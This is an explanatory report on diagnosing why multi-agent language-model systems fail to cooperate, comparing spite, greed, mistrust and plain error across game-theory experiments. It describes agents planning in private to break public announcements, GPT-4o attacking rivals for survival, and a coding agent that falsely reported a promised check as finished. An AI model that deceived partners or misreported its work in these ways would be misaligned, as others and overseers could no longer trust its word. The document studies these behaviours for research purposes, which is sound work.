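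The agents' proposals were more revealing. Greedy agents and saboteurs both proposed deals that were good for themselves, but the greedy agents' deals were still fairly good for the group, while the saboteurs' deals were bad for it. When the saboteur had an assigned target, its proposals also gave that target a lower score. An investigator could similarly check whether an agent with unknown motives passes over deals that would help others without making itself worse off.

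The comparison has limits. Abdelnabi and colleagues told the saboteur it would score more if the talks failed than from any deal, so it had a reason to wreck them even without spite. GPT-4's saboteurs were also easy to notice because they openly argued against what most of the others wanted. An agent with hostile aims of its own might be more careful. A less capable model may not be able to follow instructions to sabotage. GPT-3.5 failed to turn them into suitable proposals, so its failed negotiations would be weak evidence of the motive it was assigned.

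### Harm that nobody asked for

There seems to be little published evidence of language models acting out of spite without such instructions. More studies test whether models will harm others for gain or as punishment.

*Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025) placed pairs of agents in a simulation where they were running out of energy and could attack each other to get more. GPT-4o attacked in 83.3% of trials, but in only 16.7% when the prompt described the situation as a game. Those figures fit five attacks in six trials and one in six, so they are very imprecise. Five other models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, never attacked. One agent wrote that it was considering an attack because that might be the only way to survive, which suggests harm for gain. An experimenter could check this by giving the agent enough energy and seeing whether it still attacks.

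Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, tested punishment. A model gave 50 points to a partner, learned that the partner had given nothing back, and could then give up 6 points to remove 30 of the partner's. Doing so could be punishment or spite, and offering the model the same choice after its partner had been generous would help tell the two apart. In *Outraged AI* (2025), a model watched someone divide 30 points with a third party and could give up as many as 9 of its own 10 points to reduce the divider's earnings to zero. The model had lost nothing in the split, so giving up more points when the split was more unfair would suggest punishment.

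Language models may also be less inclined to punish than people. In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025), seven copies of a model played a public goods game, in which each player gains by keeping its tokens but all do better if everyone contributes. Agents that joined a group with sanctions could pay 1 token to give another agent 1 or to take 3 away. People in a similar experiment punished 1.66 times for each reward. The ratio for the models ranged from 0.00 for GPT-4o to 0.88 for OpenAI's o3-mini on its highest reasoning setting. A low ratio doesn't rule out spite, though, because it doesn't show whether the few punished agents had kept their tokens or contributed them.

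In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, Teo (2026) looked at who was punished when six sizes of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 model played a public goods game. Agents could pay 1 token to take 3 from another player. In the models with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters, players who had contributed more received more punishment, so this isn't punishment for free-riding. It doesn't look like revenge either, because agents that had just been punished were hardly more or less likely to punish in the next round.

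This looks like spite, but the behaviour varied between models. It was close to absent in the models with 0.5 and 3 billion parameters, and the 32-billion model punished low contributors instead. Teo considers the behaviour reflexive because it was already present in the first round. This was true of two of the three models, but the 7-billion model began by punishing low contributors.

A simpler explanation is that some models give a large number to whichever player has a large number next to its name. An experimenter could test this by changing the rule so that each point gives the recipient 3 tokens instead of taking 3 away. A spiteful agent should stop assigning points, while an agent that matches numbers should keep assigning them to the same players. Even if spite did explain the result, small models from a family as old as Qwen 2.5 are weak evidence about current systems.

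### Learning spite from relative scores

Training might make agents spiteful by rewarding them for doing better than others (Center on Long-Term Risk, *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, 2023).

Suppose an agent's reward is its own score minus the average score of the *n* − 1 other agents. Each point another agent loses is then worth 1/(*n* − 1) points to it, so *s* = 1/(*n* − 1). With four agents, *s* is 1/3, and training should teach an agent to dare in Chicken whatever it expects the other driver to do. With ten agents, *s* is only 1/9, but daring is still worthwhile if the other driver's chance of swerving is above 31%, instead of 50%.

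Rankings can have the same effect. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Competitions Without Spiteful Incentives* describes a hypothetical repeated Prisoner's Dilemma tournament in which players can occasionally inflict a large loss on another player without losing points themselves. A player gains nothing directly from doing so if only points matter, but may move up a place if prizes depend on rank.

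An agent that harms others during this training does so for gain, because the harm raises its reward. It has learned spite only if it continues when relative scores no longer matter. An experimenter can test this by telling the trained agent that only its own points count, then varying how many of them it must give up for each point of another agent's that it destroys. An agent that values the other's loss should stop once that number exceeds *s*. If it continues however high the number goes, it may only be repeating a habit.

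To reduce spite, the Center on Long-Term Risk suggests not selecting AI systems for relative performance, and filtering out human feedback that might favour spite. It acknowledges that a less spiteful system could be easier to exploit. In the ultimatum game, for example, a proposer who knows the responder has *s* = 1/3 must offer at least 25%, but can offer almost nothing to one who is indifferent to the proposer's payoff. The Center doesn't think this makes reducing spite a mistake, partly because other agents would exploit the change only if they knew about it.

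## What communication before play reveals about the cause

Two drivers who crash because each misjudged the other could have avoided it by talking first. A driver who wanted the crash would talk only to deceive. Experimenters can use this difference by having agents play a game without messages, then adding a message stage with the same payoffs and checking whether the breakdowns stop.

The messages have to be cheap talk, meaning that they have no direct effect on payoffs, don't commit agents to an action and can't be verified. If the experimenter fined agents for lying, a message would work like a contract, and any improvement might come from the fine.

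Cheap talk can fail even when everyone would benefit from it. If the listener ignores every message, the speaker has no reason to say anything meaningful, and if the messages are meaningless, the listener is right to ignore them. Game theorists call this a babbling equilibrium. Because every cheap-talk game has one, the theory can predict where talk could help without predicting that it will.

### What talk should fix

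Suppose the lever game has ten equally good levers, now numbered so that the agents can name them. If one agent names a lever, the other does best to pull it, and the speaker has no reason to lie, so they match every time instead of 10% of the time. If both speak at once, they will probably name different levers, but neither minds giving way, so they should agree after another round or two of messages.

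In Battle of the Sexes, the outcome depends on who can speak. Suppose each player gets 2 for meeting at their own favourite event, 1 for meeting at the other event and 0 if they don't meet. Without messages, there is an equilibrium in which each goes to their own favourite two-thirds of the time. They meet only 44% of the time, and each gets 2/3 on average. If only one of them can speak, she names her favourite, the other follows, and they always meet.

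If both speak at once, each is tempted to name their own favourite. Suppose they go to the event they both named if they agree, and otherwise play as if nobody had spoken. Let *q* be the probability that each names their own favourite. The expected payoffs are then:

- from naming one's own favourite, 2(1 − *q*) + (2/3)*q*
- from naming the other's favourite, *q* + (2/3)(1 − *q*)

These are equal when *q* is 0.8, so the two people name the same event only 32% of the time. They sometimes meet by luck after naming different events, which brings the total to 62%. The negotiators who each demanded 60 of 100 face a similar problem. If only one announces 60, they should split the money 60–40, but if both do, their demands still clash, only earlier.

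Talk shouldn't affect a selfish player in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, who does better by defecting whatever the other player says or does. It also can't solve a commitment problem, because the messages aren't binding, and it does little to help states that have reason to conceal their strength.

A spiteful agent may use messages to do more damage. In the Stag Hunt from the first section, suppose a hunter is spiteful enough to hunt hare even when its partner hunts stag. If it expects the partner to believe its message, its best strategy is to announce stag and then hunt hare. A partner that believes the message hunts stag and gets 0. Without the message, a doubtful partner might have hunted hare and earned 3 points.

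### Messages that are worth sending even when false

Talk ought to help hunters who merely mistrust each other, but Robert Aumann argued in 1990 that sometimes it can't. Charness (2000), in *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*, describes the argument, which uses a Stag Hunt with these payoffs:

| | Partner hunts stag | Partner hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| Hunt stag | 9, 9 | 0, 8 |
| Hunt hare | 8, 0 | 7, 7 |

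Hunting stag is the better choice only if the partner is more than 7/8 likely to hunt stag too. A hunter does better if the partner hunts stag, getting 9 instead of 0 when hunting stag and 8 instead of 7 when hunting hare. Hunters will therefore announce stag whichever animal they plan to hunt. A listener who was 60% sure the partner would hunt stag should still be 60% sure after the announcement, and should hunt hare.

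A message is self-committing if the speaker would want to carry it out once the listener believed it, and self-signalling if the speaker wants the listener to believe it only when it is true. In Battle of the Sexes, "I'm going to the boxing" is both. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, "I'll cooperate" is neither, because a speaker who was believed would gain by defecting. In Aumann's game, "I'll hunt stag" is not self-signalling, but it is self-committing, because a hunter whose partner hunts stag gets 9 from joining in and 8 from hunting hare.

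Joseph Farrell and Matthew Rabin were less pessimistic. They accepted Aumann's argument but suspected that talk would work anyway. A speaker who expects the listener to believe her does best by telling the truth, so believing her is as consistent as doubting her. Farrell also thought Aumann's argument was compelling if the speaker had already chosen what to hunt, but less so if she chose after speaking.

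### Testing the predictions on people

*Communication in the Battle of the Sexes Game* (Cooper, DeJong and colleagues, 1989) compared play without messages with three kinds of communication: a message from one player, one round of messages from both, and three rounds from both. One-way messages worked best, as the theory predicts. Two-way messages produced more conflict, though one round helped somewhat and three rounds helped more. *Communicating in a Coordination Game with Private Information* (Cabrales, Drouvelis and colleagues, 2025) found that one-way messages also led to higher payoffs when the players had private information. About 80% of players revealed it truthfully.

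In a Stag Hunt, two-way messages can help more than one-way messages. The game in *Communication in Coordination Games* (1992), by Cooper, DeJong and colleagues, paid each player 1,000 if both hunted stag, 800 for hunting hare whatever the partner did, and 0 for hunting stag alone. According to Charness, in the last 11 of 22 rounds, both players hunted stag in 0% of cases without messages, 53% with one-way messages and 90% with two-way messages. A likely reason is that both hunters need reassurance, and one-way messages leave the speaker unsure whether the listener believed her.

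An experimenter could compare one-way with two-way messages to find out whether agents disagree about the best outcome or mistrust each other. Disagreement is the more likely cause if one-way messages work better, and mistrust is more likely if two-way messages do. But this test isn't dependable, because one-way messages sometimes also work very well in a Stag Hunt, where the problem is mistrust.

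They did in Charness's own experiment. He had 252 people in Barcelona, mostly students, play for ten rounds with partners drawn at random. In each pair, one player marked an intended choice on a slip of paper, which went to the other player. Charness used three sets of Stag Hunt payoffs, one of which was Aumann's payoffs multiplied by ten. In another condition, the sender had to choose before writing the message, and the receiver knew this.

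| Condition | Pairs that both cooperated | Senders who announced cooperation | Of those, senders who cooperated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stag Hunt, no messages | 16% | – | – |
| Stag Hunt, message before choice | 86% | 95% | 94% |
| Stag Hunt, message after choice | 38% | 82% | 57% |
| Prisoner's Dilemma, message before choice | 2% | 79% | 10% |

The jump from 16% to 86% is strong evidence against Aumann's argument as a prediction of what people do. The effect was about the same for all three sets of payoffs, even though the confidence a player needed in their partner to make hunting stag worthwhile ranged from 2/3 to 7/8. But messages had much less effect when the sender had already chosen, as Farrell had suggested. Of the six groups in that condition, two hunted stag almost every time, two soon hunted hare almost every time, and two were still mixed after ten rounds. With so few groups, the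 difference between 38% and 16% could be due to chance.

Aumann's point seems to matter for some groups of people. Charness describes an experiment by Clark, Kay and Sefton in which both players sent messages. When both had announced stag, they hunted it 96% of the time with the 1992 payoffs, under which a hare hunter gains nothing by lying. With payoffs like Aumann's, they did so only 50% of the time. Yet when Charness tried the same Aumann-like payoffs with one-way messages, 84% of pairs reached joint stag. So if players in a Stag Hunt still fail to coordinate on stag after talking, mistrust may still be the cause.

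### Promises, guilt and goodwill

The main objection to this method is that talking can change agents' motives as well as reveal their plans. A player who says "I'll cooperate" may feel guilty about breaking that promise, and a friendly conversation may make the players care more about each other. Either could raise cooperation in a Prisoner's Dilemma, where the players have nothing to coordinate. Charness cites a 1977 experiment by Dawes, McTavish and Shaklee in which people facing a similar dilemma contributed significantly more to a public good after talking in person. So even if talking ends a breakdown, miscoordination may not have caused it.

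One reply is to restrict the messages, since a mark on a slip of paper should create less guilt and goodwill than a conversation. Charness's Prisoner's Dilemma supports this, as only 7 of the senders' 71 announcements of cooperation were true, and receivers hardly ever trusted them. A feeling of obligation is therefore unlikely to fully explain the 86% in the Stag Hunt.

A dislike of lying could still be part of the explanation, because senders stood to gain different amounts from breaking a promise in the two games. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, they gained 30 pesetas if the receiver cooperated and 60 if not. In Aumann's game, with payoffs multiplied by ten, a sender who is 85% sure that the receiver will hunt stag can expect 76.5 pesetas from hunting stag and 78.5 from hunting hare. A dislike of lying worth 5 pesetas would be enough to make her keep a promise to hunt stag, but it would have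 had no visible effect in the Prisoner's Dilemma. A better control would be a Prisoner's Dilemma in which defecting gains only a few pesetas.

Another reply is to compare messages sent before and after the choice. A promise can't influence a choice the sender has already made, so any remaining effect has to come through the receiver. The drop from 86% to 38% suggests that messages work largely by affecting what senders later do, or what receivers expect them to do. But it doesn't show whether senders kept their word out of honesty or because they expected the receiver to believe them and hunt stag.

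Experimenters can also compare free and restricted messages, as *When Numbers Start Talking* (2026) does with language models. When two models instructed to be selfish played a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, they cooperated more if they could write to each other in ordinary language. Numeric messages and random messages had no such effect. Because this game has no coordination problem, ordinary language must have done something other than reduce miscoordination. It may have led the models to act out a promise, or made the situation look more like one in which people cooperate.

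### Switching a channel on and off for language models

In *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, Madmoun and Lahlou (2025) had language models play a four-player Stag Hunt and let each send one word before choosing. The messages raised cooperation from 0% to 96.7% in groups of four different models, and from 52.2% to 100% in groups made up of two same-family pairs. This fits the explanation that the models had failed to cooperate because they weren't confident the others would, a doubt that one word from each player could remove.

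Madmoun and Lahlou also tested messages in a repeated public goods game in which players could pay to punish each other. The game multiplied contributions by 1.6 and shared them among the four players, so a player got back only 0.4 of each token they contributed. Messages raised contributions from 48% to 71%, but average payoffs fell from 184.4 to 127.5. Madmoun and Lahlou attribute the fall to players exploiting and punishing those who signalled cooperation. An experimenter who measured only contributions would have missed that messages left the players worse off, and would have concluded that they had repaired the breakdown.

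With a multiplier of 4, contributions rose from 55% to 100% when players could talk. But in a group of four, that multiplier gives players back a full token for each one they contribute. A player loses nothing by contributing, so there is no dilemma, and the result doesn't show that talk can overcome a conflict of interest.

Including a game with no miscoordination to repair helps show whether messages repair miscoordination. Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026), in *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, included such a game, Harmony, when they tested four small open-weight models: Qwen 2.5, Falcon 3, Granite 3.3 and Gemma 2. Copies of the same model played ten rounds of one of four games, with or without a one-sentence message from each player before every choice. In Harmony, option A gives a higher payoff than option B whatever the other player does, and both players do best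 if both choose it. In the other games, A means cooperating, swerving or hunting stag.

| Game | Both chose A, no messages | Both chose A, with messages |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 42% | 72% |
| Chicken | 48% | 75% |
| Stag Hunt | 56% | 83% |
| Harmony | 58% | 83% |

If messages had worked by resolving miscoordination or mistrust, they should have made little difference in Harmony, but they helped there almost as much as in the Stag Hunt. The improvement in the Prisoner's Dilemma is weaker evidence about the cause, because the players met repeatedly and didn't know when the game would end, which can make cooperation worthwhile even for selfish players.

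The explanation seems to be that, without messages, Qwen and Granite switched between A and B in more than 90% of rounds, even in Harmony, where B is always a mistake. Messages mostly stopped this. Falcon and Gemma, which didn't switch this way, chose A about as often with messages as without in both Harmony and the Stag Hunt. In the Stag Hunt results alone, this fault in how Qwen and Granite played would have looked like mistrust.

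Extra text can also affect a model's choice regardless of what it means. Lorè and colleagues replayed recorded games and replaced the partner's message with irrelevant sentences such as "The sky is blue." For Falcon, these reduced the expected rate of switching about as much as real messages did. For Qwen, real messages reduced it by 12.9 percentage points and irrelevant text by 7.4, but the same irrelevant text increased it by 8.2 points when it appeared to come from the partner. *When Numbers Start Talking* (2026), a separate paper that shares its main title with the study of numerical messages, reports that random sequences could reduce cooperation even between two agents instructed to be cooperative. Besides turning a channel on and off, an experimenter therefore needs a condition in which the agents receive meaningless messages.

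### How often models break their word

When an agent announces one action and then takes another, this looks like good evidence of bad faith. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) told nine models what they had supposedly announced and what the other players had announced, then asked them to choose an action. Across six one-shot games, the models departed from their announcements in 56.6% of cases.

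This figure is a poor measure of bad faith, because the models hadn't chosen the announcements, and some of the announcements were bad plans. In one game, for example, a bar is pleasant only if fewer than half of the players go. If everyone has announced that they will go, a player who stays at home helps both itself and the group. The models departed from an announcement 72.9% of the time when they could gain by it without harming the group, and 38.4% of the time when they could gain only at the group's expense. Most models usually didn't mention in their written reasoning that they were breaking a promise.

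Models that write their own announcements break them too. In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had groups of five agents play ten rounds, writing a private plan, making a public announcement and then choosing in each round. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 never broke an announcement in a game where the lowest effort in the group limits everyone's reward, while Meta's Llama 4 Maverick broke 98.6% of its announcements in the bar game. Rates also differed widely for the same model across games, so the results don't suggest a fixed tendency to deceive.

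The private plans help distinguish planned deception from a change of mind. In the conditions with the most broken announcements, over 90% of the breaks were in the plan. In a game where someone has to volunteer for the good of the group, only 4.5% of the breaks by OpenAI's GPT-5.2 were planned. Shi and colleagues caution that a written plan may not reflect how the model reaches its decision. The instructions also asked separately what the agent would do and what it would say, which may have suggested that the two could differ.

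An agent that breaks its announcement can still be cooperating. In the Diner's Dilemma, five people split a restaurant bill equally. An expensive dish gives the person who orders it 5 more points of enjoyment than a cheap one and adds 6 to the bill, of which that person pays only 1.2. Each person therefore gains by ordering the expensive dish, but everyone gets 2 points if all five order it and 3 if none do. GPT-5.2 and Llama both broke nearly all their announcements in this game. Groups of GPT-5.2 agents ordered the expensive dish, while groups of Llama agents announced the expensive dish and then ordered the cheap one, earning 2.99 points each.

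In mixed groups, the models seemed to use announcements for different purposes. A single Llama agent tended to order the cheap dish when the others announced that they would, and the others then ordered the expensive one. When one Llama agent was grouped with four Claude agents, it averaged 0.02 points and each Claude agent averaged 2.62. The Claude agents' choices were deliberate, but the result also depended on this difference in how the models used announcements.

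In groups that mixed Claude and GPT-5.2, both models usually announced the cheap dish in the first round and ordered the expensive one. By the fourth round, they were truthfully announcing the expensive dish, and the trust scores they gave each other had risen from about 1.3 to 4.0 out of 5, but they still earned 2 points each. The breakdown continued even though the models had better information about each other's plans, which is what we would expect if the incentive to defect caused it.

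Promises to cooperate may also deserve more trust than threats. In *Playing Against the Machine* (2026), people who played a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma against an AI kept 94–98% of their promises to cooperate but carried out only 50% of their threats to punish. Keeping such a promise can be profitable when the game continues, so this isn't clear evidence that people kept their promises to avoid guilt.

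### When talk makes no difference

If messages don't reduce breakdowns, the agents may have conflicting incentives or hostile aims. They may also be unable to coordinate through messages, like the paired coding agents that explained their plans to each other and still wrote incompatible code. An agent might send uninformative messages, fail to understand the ones it receives, or be unable to change a fixed habit.

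A lack of improvement can also mean there was little left to improve. Falcon chose stag 87% of the time without messages and 86% with them, but it could respond to a clear message. When Lorè and colleagues gave it standardised messages after a round in which its partner had chosen A, its expected switching rate was about 40 percentage points higher if the partner announced a selfish aim rather than a mutually beneficial one.

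An experimenter can check whether an agent can use a channel by first testing it on the numbered levers. In the first test, a scripted partner announces a lever and always pulls it. An agent that understands the message and wants to score should pull the same one. In the second, the agent announces a lever and the partner always pulls the one it names. A selfish agent gains nothing by lying here, so one that regularly names one lever and pulls another probably can't connect its messages to its choices, unless it is spiteful enough to give up its own point to deny the partner one. If an agent fails either test, its failure to improve in a Stag Hunt is weak evidence about whether it trusts its partner.

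## Errors of understanding, execution and recording that look like conflict

An agent that announces one lever and pulls another may be unable to connect its words with its moves, but in a log of its games this would look like a series of broken promises. Unintentional errors like this can enter at any step between the prompt and the dataset. In a typical experiment, software turns the payoffs into a prompt. A model reads the prompt, guesses what its partner will do and writes a reply. A program called a parser then extracts the move from the reply and records it in a table, and an analyst counts how often each model defected.

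| Step | Innocent fault | How it can look |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the payoffs | The agent thinks a crash in Chicken is worth 2 instead of 0 | Aggression |
| Predicting the partner | The agent misses that its partner is taking turns | Stubborn insistence on its own favourite |
| Carrying out the choice | The agent stops work without unlocking a shared file | Hoarding |
| Writing the reply | The agent reaches a length limit and returns nothing | Whatever move the software enters instead |
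| Parsing the reply | The program picks up a move that the agent considered and rejected | Deliberate defection |
| Analysing the data | A script counts missing data as zeros | A trait the agent doesn't have |

### Moves that no agent made

In *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*, Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026) corrected their earlier results after checking them against the raw transcripts of 1,855 games between seven models. Most of the problems came from limiting each reply to 1,024 tokens (the chunks of text that language models read and write). Models that reason before answering often used all 1,024 tokens on hidden reasoning and returned an empty reply.

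In a study of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, the parser recorded each empty reply as a defection. Empty replies made up 1,498 of the 1,920 moves (78%) recorded for Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, so the data would have shown it defecting in most rounds even if it had cooperated every time it answered. It beat all six other models, and the first version of the study credited it with "strategic defection timing".

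The defaults also lowered the overall recorded cooperation rate, which fell to 76%. Among genuine replies, cooperation stayed at roughly 89–95% through all 15 rounds. An analyst could easily have mistaken the recorded decline for a gradual loss of trust.

In other games, the same silence looked like different traits. In a bluffing game, players could claim a higher number than the one they secretly held. The parser replaced empty replies with the lowest possible claim, so a model that returned nothing seemed never to bluff. In an auction, the default was the theoretically optimal bid, so Kimi K2 appeared to bid perfectly although nearly 89% of its replies were unusable. In a game where two players try to say the same word, 35.7% of the recorded moves were fragments the parser had taken from unfinished replies, which would have looked like a failure to find a focal point.

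Pechon-Elkins and Chun repaired what they could with a validity mask, which marks a move as valid only if it matches what the raw reply contains. They then dropped a model's results for any game in which fewer than half its moves were valid, which removed Kimi K2 altogether.

Masking only the empty replies may not be enough in a repeated game, because the partner reacts to the moves the software enters in their place. If the partner retaliates against a defection that never happened, its reply is valid, so the mask leaves the retaliation in the data. Discarding the whole game is safer. The false defections also lowered the Prisoner's Dilemma ratings of the models that faced them by 116–144 points, on a scale where a model rated 50 points higher wins about 57% of the time.

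Another error occurred in the analysis, after the games were over. The first version reported that two models stopped bluffing when the experimenters described the bluffing game in formal or bare terms. But the reworded games left out a field that the analysis script needed, and the script recorded the missing data as a bluffing rate of zero. In the corrected results, Claude Haiku 4.5 bluffed with a low number about 59% of the time, whatever the wording. GPT-4o-mini's rate rose from 8% to at least 65% with the new descriptions. A validity mask wouldn't have caught this error, since all but one of the 1,200 moves were valid.

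### Recognising a pattern without following it

An agent can also answer properly and still fail to use what it knows. In *Playing repeated games with large language models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's GPT-4 played ten rounds of Battle of the Sexes with a simple program. Each player scored 10 for meeting at its own favourite event, 7 for meeting at the other's and nothing for going alone. The program alternated between the two events, as people often do in this game, but GPT-4 went to its own favourite every time, so they met in only half of the rounds.

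This was bad for GPT-4 as well, though it looks like a selfish player holding out for the better deal. GPT-4 averaged 5 points a round and would have averaged 8.5 by taking turns. To find out whether it had noticed that its partner was alternating, Akata and colleagues asked it to predict the partner's next move. Its predictions were correct from the fifth round, or from the third when it only watched two other players play the same game.

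GPT-4 coordinated better when the prompt asked it to predict its partner's move before choosing its own. It could probably recognise the partner's pattern but didn't apply it to its own choice. Spite is an unlikely explanation. A player that valued each point its partner lost at more than 0.7 of a point of its own would also have refused to coordinate on the partner's preferred option, but being asked for a prediction would give it no reason to change its choice.

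Predicting the partner's move may have helped the model just by giving it room to think. In the preprint *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (2023), the models had to state their choice in a single token, without reasoning first. An experimenter could test this explanation by asking the model to restate the rules before choosing, instead of predicting the partner's move.

GPT-4 is now several generations old. *FAIRGAME* (2025) had later models play a repeated Battle of the Sexes. Claude 3.5 Sonnet coordinated almost perfectly by the end, GPT-4o did moderately well and Llama 3.1 405B mostly failed. Those models are also out of date, but comparing an agent's prediction with its choice works for any model.

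Without such a test, it's hard to show that an agent misjudged its partner. Ishfaq and Melo (2026), in *ToMAS*, examined 242 records of AI teams that an earlier dataset had labelled as misalignment between agents. They looked for records that showed what one agent knew or intended, and showed another agent acting without taking this into account. Only 39 (16%) clearly qualified. Another 36 had no partner with an identifiable role, belief or intention to misjudge, and 21 were ambiguous, for example because several readings fitted equally well. Because the criteria were strict, the remaining records may contain more such errors that could not be isolated.

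### A shared lake emptied in a month

Agents that can't foresee the effects of their choices may overuse a shared resource, even though overuse is a standard example of how selfishness can harm a group. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduces GovSim, a simulation in which five copies of a model share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month, the copies privately choose how much to catch, see what the others caught and then talk. The remaining fish double in number, up to the 100-ton limit, but the lake collapses if fewer than 5 tons are left.

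If each agent catches 10 tons a month, the lake refills every time and each ends the year with 120 tons. If each catches 20 tons in the first month, no fish are left and each ends the year with only those 20 tons. In this scenario and two equivalent ones about pasture and pollution, Llama 3 70B and Claude 3 Haiku exhausted the resource in the first month of every run. GPT-4o did best, but kept the resource going for the full 12 months in only 53% of runs.

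Greed could explain this, as could fear that the others would take everything first. To see whether the models understood the situation, Piatti and colleagues tested each one on four skills, with 150 problems per skill. The last column below shows how much of the variation in survival time between models each test accounts for.

| Skill | Share of differences in survival time |
|---|---|
| Understanding how the simulation works | 69% |
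| Choosing a sustainable catch alone | 92% |
| Calculating the sustainable catch, told that everyone takes the same | 76% |
| Calculating it after working out what others will take | 82% |

Models that understood the simulation better made the resource last longer. But stronger models tend to do better on every test, so we can't tell from these figures which skill mattered. The strongest link was with choosing a sustainable catch when alone, but it is also the hardest to interpret, because a greedy model would fail that test just as a confused one would. Failing a test that has a correct numerical answer is better evidence that a model didn't understand.

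Piatti and colleagues also tried a remedy based on the moral question "What if everybody does that?" They told each agent that the resource would shrink if everyone took more than a stated amount. On average, the resource lasted four months longer. As *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) explains, the remedy assumes that agents fail to predict the long-term consequences of what they do. An agent that understood those consequences and didn't care should have carried on as before.

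But the remedy could have worked in other ways. It did the arithmetic for the agents, and it gave all five the same figure to settle on, much like a focal point. An experimenter could separate these effects by giving some agents only the figure and asking others to imagine everyone acting alike, without a figure.

For comparison, Piatti and colleagues added a fifth agent after four GPT-4o agents had shared a resource for three months. They told the newcomer to maximise its own profit and ignore the others' welfare. The share of runs that lasted the full year fell from 53% to 33%, and equality fell from 94 to 72, on a scale where 100 means that every agent gained the same amount. Claude 3 Haiku's groups had collapsed with an equality of 91, which suggests that a shared mistake hurts everyone alike while one greedy agent leaves unequal gains. But groups of Llama 3 8B agents scored only 57 without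 a greedy newcomer, so inequality is at most a hint of deliberate conflict.

These survival rates are weak evidence about current models, but researchers still use the simulation, as in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026).

### Broken promises and forgotten locks

Agents that understand a task can still fail a partner while carrying it out. In the 652 tasks of *CooperBench*, two coding agents each had to add a feature to the same software. They worked in separate copies and could message each other. A task counted as solved only if their changes merged and passed the tests for both features, so neither agent could succeed by thwarting the other. The researchers had checked that each pair of features could work together.

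They also gave both features to a single agent to see how much of the failure came from working as a pair. Pairs based on GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved about 25% of the tasks, roughly half as many as one agent working alone. One of the Qwen models did badly in both settings, so its low score in a pair isn't evidence of poor teamwork. The baseline is imperfect because a single agent sees both features, while each member of a pair sees only its own. Some of the gap therefore comes from dividing up the information.

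Messages reduced the number of clashing edits but didn't significantly raise the success rate. In one case, two agents agreed on which lines each would edit but never discussed the values their code should use. The researchers read 50 failed runs and sorted the causes by hand, although they used a model to label the outward symptoms of all the failures:

- In 42%, an agent had heard its partner's plan but worked as if it didn't exist (a gap in *expectation*).
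- In 32%, an agent didn't do what it had promised (*commitment*).
- In 26%, the agents failed to exchange what they needed to know, for example because one left a direct question unanswered (*communication*).

Any of these errors could be mistaken for bad faith. One agent promised to add a check at particular lines and later reported that it had finished, but the check was missing from the merged code. Its partner couldn't see the first agent's copy of the code and had relied on the report. The first agent had nothing to gain from misleading its partner, since a failed task counted against both, but in a bargaining game the same report would look like a lie told for advantage.

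In Fearon's theory, a commitment problem arises when an agent would later profit from breaking its word. In a gap in commitment, by contrast, an agent may wrongly believe it has kept its word. A penalty for breaking promises might not help such an agent, but asking it to paste the finished code into a message would let its partner check.

Newer models still leave work unfinished. *CLASHarness* tested 15 models on 600 rounds of computer work in which other agents' reports were often outdated or contradictory. GPT-6 Astra did best, passing about 67% of the individual checks, but it completed only 28.7% of the rounds. Across models, between 58% and 72% of closing actions, such as releasing shared locks, failed. An agent locked out of a file by such a failure could easily conclude that another agent was keeping it locked on purpose.

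The strongest models seldom reached the limit on the number of steps. GPT-6 Astra did so in 1.0% of rounds and Claude Opus 5 in 0.5%. They usually stopped on their own with the closing steps undone. Gemini 3.5 Flash reached the limit in 89.2% of rounds, so in many of its failures the limit probably cut it off before it could finish.

*CLASHarness* says the leading models forget to release locks, but its checks can only show that they didn't release them. Forgetting seems the most likely reason, because the other agents' messages were recorded in advance, so no live agent was waiting for the lock, and the model had no obvious use for it after it stopped working. An experimenter could test this by telling the agent that it still holds a lock and that another agent needs the file. An agent that forgot should release it. The experimenter could also have software release the lock automatically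 and see whether the agent takes it back.

### When a refusal passes for a mistake

An investigator who has seen many such faults may start to excuse choices that were deliberate. Akata and colleagues also had GPT-4 play a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with a partner that defected in the first round and cooperated in every round after that. GPT-4 never cooperated again after the first defection. It still defected in every round when the experimenters told it in advance that the partner would defect only once, so its behaviour is hard to attribute to a failure to notice that the partner had changed.

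In both of these games, GPT-4 failed to cooperate even though it could predict what its partner would do or had been told. It missed out on 7 points by going to its favourite event alone instead of joining its partner, whereas defecting against a cooperative partner earned it 10 points instead of 8. When an informed agent's choice loses it points, an error is a plausible explanation, while a choice that gains it points is more likely to be deliberate.

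Maximising points doesn't fully explain GPT-4's defections. It began to cooperate again when the experimenters told it the other player sometimes made mistakes, although defecting would still have earned it more points in a game of known length. It may have been punishing the other player's first defection, or responding to the wording of the prompt.

In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, models that reason before answering cooperated less across a range of economic games than models that don't. A low rate of cooperation is therefore only weak evidence that a model is confused. But reasoning models are the most likely to run out of tokens before they answer, so any such comparison needs a count of empty replies.

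Another way to spot a disguised refusal is to vary who benefits from the mistake. Suppose an agent finishes its work but fails to release 12 of its 20 file locks, and a rival needs 10 of the 20 files. If the agent leaves 6 of the rival's files and 6 of the others locked, forgetfulness explains this well. If it leaves all 10 of the rival's files locked and only 2 of the others, it was probably keeping the rival out. An agent would also look suspicious if it could do a task alone but failed at the same step whenever success would help a particular partner.

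### Checks to make before inferring a motive

| Check | Mistake it prevents | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Ask what each outcome pays, and to whom | Blaming a confused agent or excusing an informed one | An agent that knows the rules but doesn't apply them |
| Ask what the partner will do next | Taking a poor prediction for stubbornness | The question may change how the agent plays |
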